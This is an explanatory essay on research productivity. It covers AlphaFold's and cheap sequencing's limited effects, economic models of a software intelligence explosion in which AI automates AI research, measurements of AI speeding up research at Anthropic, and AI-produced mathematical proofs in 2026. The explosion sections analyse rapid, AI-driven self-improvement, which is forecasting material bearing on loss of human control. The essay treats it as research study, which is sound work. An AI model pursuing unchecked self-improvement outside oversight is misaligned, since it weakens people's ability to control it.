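The comparison can't show how much research AlphaFold added in total, because scientists may have moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Solved proteins also started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones. Even if none of the extra papers replaced work on solved proteins, a 16 to 25 percent increase for unsolved proteins would increase total research on all these proteins by only about a tenth.

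Studies of individual researchers found small effects on how many papers they published. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10 percent more citations, and they published 4 percent more papers in high-impact journals. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published 2.5 percent more papers and submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than comparable colleagues. They caution that they can't establish cause and effect, because researchers who were about to become more productive may have been more likely to adopt the tool. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, received support from Google DeepMind for the study.

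Researchers disagree more about whether AlphaFold leads experimenters to unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans measured how much of each of 530,000 proteins AlphaFold2 could predict with high confidence. For a protein that it covered fully, new experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent. First structures of previously unsolved proteins did not increase, and the newly solved proteins were more often close relatives of known ones. The 41 percent rise could have occurred without an increase in total structures if laboratories shifted effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones.

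Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using 245,000 structures from the same archive. The share of projects' structures that were novel had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. A share can't keep falling at the same rate forever, though, so some of that gap might have appeared without AlphaFold2. The two results are compatible, because a decline can stop without first structures becoming more common.

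### Why treatments did not follow

Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on proteins whose structures were unsolved before AlphaFold. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret. So far, AlphaFold has had a clearer effect on basic biology than on drug discovery.

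There is also little sign that cheap sequencing has led to a comparable rise in validated drug targets, meaning proteins that a drug can act on and that researchers have shown to influence a disease. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15 percent of these, or roughly 675. Much research still concentrates on proteins that scientists knew before the Human Genome Project. These figures are current totals, so they don't show how many targets sequencing has added since 2003. Annual drug approvals have roughly doubled since the 2000s, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 170,000-fold between 2001 and 2022.

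A simple calculation shows why the two numbers can differ so much. Suppose one step accounts for a share s of a project's cost, and that step becomes k times cheaper. Then, for the same budget,

gain in completed projects = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If sequencing accounts for a tenth of a project's cost and becomes a million times cheaper, the same budget can fund only 1.11 times as many projects. Making sequencing free would add almost nothing more. A tenfold gain is possible only if the step that becomes cheaper originally accounted for at least nine tenths of the cost.

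Researchers can also use the savings to sequence many more genomes and study questions they could not afford to study before. But the benefit grows more slowly than the number of genomes. As with collider data, a study looking for a link between a gene and a disease needs a hundred times as many genomes to be ten times as precise.

As sequencing became cheaper, other steps began to limit progress. NHGRI's cost series excludes the cost of interpreting the results, and a millionfold drop in sequencing costs does not reduce that cost by the same factor. Researchers who had sequences still lacked protein structures, and now that they have predicted structures, they often lack evidence of what the proteins do and whether they matter in a disease.

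AlphaFold can help researchers form a hypothesis, but they still have to test it by experiment, as in the biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation, which Hill and Stein describe. Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown. The researchers then proposed that Tmem81 joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognised Bouncer. They confirmed this with further experiments and published the result in 2024.

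Drug developers need to establish a protein's role in disease through experiments in cells and animals, whose results may not hold in patients. They typically spend three to six years on research before human trials, and 10 to 15 years in total before approval. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and AlphaFold saves one year, development time falls by only 8 percent.

### One-off and lasting gains

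A new tool can raise a field's level once or raise its growth rate permanently. In the invented field described earlier, β is 2, λ is 1, research effort grows by 4 percent a year and the field advances by 2 percent. If a new tool doubles α, growth jumps to 4 percent, then gradually returns to 2 percent because the easier discoveries run out sooner. In the long run, the field's level is 41 percent higher than it would have been without the tool (a factor of 2 to the power 1/β), or about 17 years ahead of its old path.

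A lasting gain requires tools to keep improving. If α itself grows steadily, then

growth of A = (growth of α + λ × growth of S) / β

In the invented field, tools that raised α by an extra 2 percent a year would raise growth permanently from 2 to 3 percent.

Tools kept improving in the fields where research productivity fell, so the measured declines already include the benefits of better tools. If tools had been raising α by 2 percent a year, the true β of the invented field would be 3, not 2. For research productivity to do better than its past trend, tools have to improve faster than they used to.

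Sequencing looks more like a one-off gain than a permanently faster rate of improvement. By October 2011, a genome cost about 170 times less than it would have if costs had kept falling at their pre-October 2007 pace. By May 2022, the gap had shrunk to about 26-fold, because costs had since fallen more slowly than before the new machines arrived. If Element's $100 reflects the full cost of a genome, the gap has since widened slightly, to around 30-fold. Another new kind of machine could bring another one-off gain.

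AlphaFold's adoption has followed a similar course. Sun and colleagues found that its use in experimental work rose quickly and then levelled off, and that data up to late 2022 were enough to predict the slowdown. AlphaFold's benefits could continue if new experiments help train better systems, which then make further experiments easier. Mohnen and Gans call this a potentially virtuous circle, but they found that the new data contain fewer unfamiliar protein families and shapes. The data do contain more structures of proteins changing shape or binding to other molecules, which could help later systems with the questions AlphaFold2 handles poorly.

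Data from the first few years of AlphaFold's use can't show whether the gain is one-off or lasting, because both would begin with faster progress. The growing effect that Hill and Stein found up to 2024 is consistent with either. A better test would count newly validated drug targets per effective researcher each year, starting well before 2021 and continuing for at least a decade after AlphaFold's adoption levels off. If the gain is lasting, the percentage growth in the number of known targets will stay above its earlier trend, even after allowing for any extra research spending, whereas after a one-off gain it will return to that trend, with the total still higher than it would have been without AlphaFold.

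Evidence from approved drugs will take longer. At the usual pace of development, a project that began with the predictions released in July 2021 would reach approval between 2031 and 2036.

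## AI research and its own rising difficulty

A sequencing machine makes biologists more productive, but people still have to do the biology. AI can increasingly do research itself, including research on how to build better AI, so each improved system can do more of the work of developing the next one. As ideas got harder to find in chip and crop research, companies and governments had to keep paying for more researchers. Improved AI systems could supply some or all of the extra effort that AI research needs.

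If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added hardware. Researchers call that outcome a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything except hardware: the design of a model, the training method, the data, and the programs that let a model use tools. Researchers hold hardware fixed because a company can copy a better program in minutes but needs years to build a chip factory.

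### The condition for acceleration

In Jones's growth equation, growth of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ, where β measures diminishing returns and λ allows for duplicated work. Let A be the level of AI software and suppose that AI does all the research. Research effort S then rises with A. If doubling A lets the same hardware run twice as many equally good AI researchers, S doubles too. More generally, S grows as A^η, and substituting this into the equation gives

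growth of A = constant × A^(λη − β)

When λη is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as A rises. When λη is smaller, growth slows down. Dividing one by the other gives the returns to research:

r = λη / β

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson choose units that make η equal to 1, so any improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies.

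Chips show that a low β isn't enough without the feedback that η measures. With a β of 0.2, and with λ and η both at 1, their r would be 5. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much chip research, so the industry needed 18 times the research effort. Feedback isn't enough if β is high, either. With λ and η still at 1, r would be about 0.3 at the β of just over 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy.

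Suppose AI takes over all AI research, hardware stays fixed, λ is 1, and the first doubling of software takes 30 days. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, by Eth and Davidson's method. At an r of 0.7, each doubling requires 2.7 times as much research as the last but has only twice the researchers, so it takes 35 percent longer, and the second doubling takes about 40 days. At an r of 1.3, each doubling requires only 1.7 times as much research, so it takes 15 percent less time, and the second takes about 26 days.

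| Doubling of software | Days at r = 0.7 | Days at r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 26 |
| Third | 54 | 22 |
| Fourth | 73 | 19 |
| Fifth | 98 | 16 |
| Total for 5 doublings | 296 | 112 |
| Total for 10 doublings | 1,605 | 162 |

If r is 1.3, the doublings shorten so fast that the equation predicts infinite performance after about 203 days. That can't happen, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the best that fixed hardware can run. If r is 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes 32 times better in under ten months. They consider this gain roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement of the best systems. Progress could therefore be fast for a year or two after automation even if r is below 1, because the initial number of AI researchers could be very large.

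Duplication makes both paths less extreme. With λ at 0.5 and the same values of r, each doubling would take 16 percent longer than the one before it in the slow case and 8 percent less time in the fast one.

### Rates of algorithmic progress

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast AI software improves. They usually measure how much less computation is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The table combines rates from Eth and Davidson with those in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

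| Task | Period | Time for the required computation to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Running image recognition | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image recognition (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training image recognition (Epoch AI) | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months |
| Running language models | 2024–2025 | about 7 months |

These rates are uncertain. For training language models, the 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figure for running them is based on the prices of freely downloadable models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and covers only a short period. Unadjusted prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen far faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test. But companies also cut prices by accepting lower margins, or by spending more on training so that a smaller model can do the same job.

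Much of the progress may also have depended on access to more hardware. Tadepalli cites an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. The other changes improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in 11 years. Anyone who already has a lot of hardware keeps the benefit of the large-scale methods, but if companies found many of these methods by training ever larger models, they may find fewer once they stop adding hardware.

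None of these rates fully captures new abilities, such as a model becoming able to write a working program. Eth and Davidson think these abilities matter more than efficiency gains on old tasks.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, introduced an early systematic attempt by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho in 2024. For image recognition, they measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and got a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 and 3.5 for two older kinds of problem-solving software, and 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need to learn.

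Eth and Davidson adjusted these results upwards. Fine-tuning and better tools add to the gains from training and might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for AI software as a whole was an r of about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them the image recognition data can't rule out an r below 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

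In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the calculation using counts of published papers and extended it to language models.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
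| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The estimate for language models, which looks like the best evidence for an explosion, depends on counting papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's computing budget and staff since late 2022. Each year, computing spending grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about 3-fold. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r at about 0.95.

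Neither measure of effort is good. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other areas, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which came largely from image recognition. OpenAI's budget leaves out academic research that the company uses for free. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

The equation may also fail at this scale. Economists designed it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, but here research effort grows by orders of magnitude. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, although even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for an experiment to finish.

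### Efficiency and capability

All the estimates so far describe AI software with one number, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible. If it were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

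Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, so it rises only when AI becomes able to do a new task. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of hardware produces on the tasks AI can already do, and it includes doing those tasks better.

Efficiency gains alone cannot keep raising research output, because people become the bottleneck. Research requires all of its tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. In Tadepalli's main version of the model, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output by at most a factor of 6. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is a factor of about 370, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Output can keep growing only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

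Improving capability alone isn't enough for a software intelligence explosion either. If AI learns new tasks but the hardware can't run any more AI researchers, the same supply of AI labour has to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires returns to research above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Converting these to continuous growth rates gives

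efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52. The central figure is an average of four rates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running language models. Using that rate alone would give returns of about 1.4, while using only the rate for the small part of progress that doesn't depend on scale would give about 0.1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. The horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining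 hours of human work.

Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to more computing power. The estimated capability returns are 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. That figure depends on an estimate of how much work each doubling automates, which comes from just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Many research projects last for months, and the tasks have clearer goals and are easier to score than most real research.

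Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

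The model has several limitations that could change its answer. In the model, AI never automates all research, although some forecasters expect that within a few years. An AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue counts only as more efficient, which may understate its value. Some of the growth rates cover different periods. The biggest omission is the hardware that AI researchers would need for experiments. All the hardware in the model runs the researchers themselves, and accounting for experiments would make an explosion less likely.

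### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which can take a lot of computing power. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra hardware, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. How much the hardware shortage would slow research depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

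Suppose research labour and computing power for experiments start out equally important, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 1, output rises 10-fold. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of additional labour would raise it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β, as it is when η is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power eventually caps research effort, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if β were below zero, meaning that ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers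 could then have caused an explosion without AI.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour still helps, but only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third. Multiplying their estimates of r by it lowers the one for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and brings all of them below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace people with computing, it should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay. These companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

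The estimate fell to −0.10 in another version, where the useful input is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's best models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two versions give different results because computation got cheaper while the best models grew. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but the best models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the input is computation, it looks like a substitute for labour, because the companies bought more of it as it got cheaper. Full-size experiments look like a necessity when they are treated as the input, since the companies kept paying for them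 as they got more expensive.

The data are too weak to decide between them, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research computing, from OpenAI in 2024, when it was a third of training computing, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and it uses training computing to explain a number calculated from training computing. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

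Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. Better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. Careful researchers can catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. They can also experiment on small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

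Reducing the computing power an experiment needs helps less if experiments have to match the size of the best models. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient training method lets a company build a better model with the same hardware, and a full-size test of the next idea then uses as much hardware as before. Small experiments avoid this problem only if their results hold at full size. To sustain an acceleration, AI researchers would also have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If their ability to predict stayed fixed, it would provide a one-off gain, like those from new tools in biology.

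An experiment could answer more of these questions than another analysis of company spending. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how many useful innovations they produce. But only a few companies have enough hardware to check whether the innovations work in the largest models.

### Do breakthroughs use up ideas faster?

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looks for diminishing returns in the words researchers use. It analyses 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treats each distinct noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status.

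The number of living ideas rose after each of three breakthroughs: the image recognition system AlexNet (2012), the Transformer (2017), which is the design behind modern language models, and large language models. Each time, the number followed an S-shaped curve towards a higher limit, then dropped below the curve. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. It seems to have begun early after large language models, but Lu and colleagues say they have too few years of data since 2022 to be sure.

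The researchers attribute the pattern to crowding. More than half of the moves between fields of computer science were into AI, and after 2017 papers increasingly concentrated on the same popular topics. As more people work on the winning approach, fewer develop the alternatives that a later breakthrough might need. Similar cycles followed cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold in structural biology. James Evans, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the 2021 study of crowding in large fields of science.

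However, nouns are only a rough measure of ideas. A term can disappear because researchers renamed a method or because everyone now takes it for granted, and a fashionable new name can be counted as an idea when it isn't one. The data also exclude work that AI companies keep private. Most importantly, a shrinking vocabulary doesn't show that AI is improving more slowly. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023, although part of that speed came from extra computing power.

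If the crowding is real, it could still lower r in the future. Existing estimates of r come from periods that include new breakthroughs, so they may be too high for a period spent refining one approach. They would be too low if AI researchers found breakthroughs more often than people have.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

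*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. By these ratings, Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it entirely alone. Because Anthropic's own model did the rating, the ratings could be consistently too generous or too harsh.

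Anthropic weighted the tasks by staff time, so if Claude's 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people still have to supervise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that checking code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it.

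To measure the pace of progress more directly, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively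 credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. When AI takes over part of a company's work, total research effort jumps and progress speeds up, even if r is 0.7. AI companies have also been adding hardware and staff. With both held fixed, progress would later keep accelerating if r is above 1, or begin to slow if r is below 1.

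## Mathematics in 2026, when reasoning became cheap

Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and a computer can often check a finished proof within hours. Mathematics therefore shows what cheap reasoning can do when experiments aren't a bottleneck. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including one that had been open for 167 years. A typical solution cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

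### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in that estimate to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If he was right, the estimate for the number of primes below x is off by only about the square root of x.

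In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had shown that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6 percent. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself is no closer to a proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released a 199-page proof that no nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie beyond a certain distance from the critical line. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says this limits the error in estimating the number of primes below x to about x to the power 7/8. For primes below 10 quadrillion, that is an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million if the full Riemann hypothesis is true.

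Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes how he and Claude divided the work. By his account, he had seen how two ideas combined in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the matching version of the real one. Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers only 41 days, starting with another result that OpenAI released on 6 October.

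Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. One took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

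Few people expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Another number theory result followed on 2 December. A team of AI agents from Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026). The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts the statistics of class groups. These groups measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes, which holds for ordinary whole numbers.

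### Algorithms and their limits

Several other results are about how quickly a computer can solve a problem. In 3-SAT, a computer has to decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three variables. Every extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Faster methods multiply the work by less than 2 for each extra variable, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this factor could never get arbitrarily close to 1.

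OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed it, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. The new method has no practical use, though. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store.

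The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is one of the most widely used calculations in computing. Since the 1960s, the best method had taken about n × log n steps for n data points. In October, OpenAI's model beat that by a margin too small to matter in practice, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI proved on 24 November that the calculation takes about n × √(log n) steps on the standard type of circuit, and that no method can do better. For a million data points, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the steps from about 20 million to 4.5 million.

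On the same day, OpenAI settled how fast matrices can be multiplied. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. The best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so for tables with 10,000 rows the number of steps falls from about a trillion to a billion, again ignoring constants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

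P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. It remains open, but on 23 November both companies proved an algebraic counterpart that researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

### What the results cost

The companies disclosed much more about some results than about others. They reported the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) or the running time of AI agents.

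| Result in 2026 | Computing | Problems attempted | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | About $2,000 | Undisclosed | Preparing the manuscripts |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | All open Millennium Prize problems and a few others | Choosing the problems |
| 372 results, October | Roughly $100 to $1,000 each | About 4,000 | Usually a single prompt |
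| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic), October | 14 million output tokens | Undisclosed | None for the core algorithm |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Guiding Claude to the right approach |

The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. For October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average thinking time of about three hours for ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues very roughly convert that time into dollars. By the same conversion, the 14 million tokens in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) would also have cost less than $1,000.

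The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize each, is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's model proved that they can. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars, thousands of times the cost of a typical October result.

The price also leaves out useful information that OpenAI got for free. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year, and that OpenAI began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Knowing that a problem has probably been solved makes it much less risky to spend money on.

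Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems, but OpenAI counts only 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or one in 17. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000 in computing. At $200,000 a year, $17,000 would pay an expert for about a month. These figures exclude the cost of developing the model.

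A test in theoretical physics had far fewer failures. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. The model got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to a day, which would cost about $800 at the same salary.

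### Were the problems ever that hard?

Experts had failed for decades to solve these problems, but more effort and a different kind of effort solved them. No person could have written 17 million lines of Lean in six weeks. People working without AI may not have reached their limit either. Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI before Alpöge's announcement, though by his own account it still has problems.

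It is harder to tell how much of mathematics is now within AI's reach, because companies announce successes and seldom report failures. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had published its ten August results without disclosing how many other problems it had tried. An unconfirmed rumour, repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a mathematics forum, put the number at about 500.

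Mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025 and counted its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short for 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Selection bias is a weaker objection to the Riemann result. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named this problem in advance as a test of advanced AI, so it wasn't just the one famous problem out of hundreds that happened to suit a machine. Traders now put the chance that P versus NP will be resolved before 2028 above 50 percent, up from 5 percent a week earlier. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5 percent was too low.

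Research productivity in mathematics almost certainly jumped in 2026, if a problem that had been open for years can now be solved for an expert's monthly salary. But nobody has yearly data on mathematical progress and research effort, so there is no estimate of β, the rate at which the remaining problems get harder. The jump could be a one-off gain, like the one biology got from new sequencing machines. The October model presumably solved the problems that were easiest for it.

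OpenAI could learn more by giving the same model the same budget for each of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems, then repeating the test with each new model. If the number of solutions per dollar kept falling between models, better models would have to offset the decline.

### Solving and understanding

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) accepts that AI can solve major problems, but argues that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding and that the race for them harms mathematics.

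In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. A proof that nobody can follow confirms the hypothesis but doesn't yet give people the new mathematics or the connection. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

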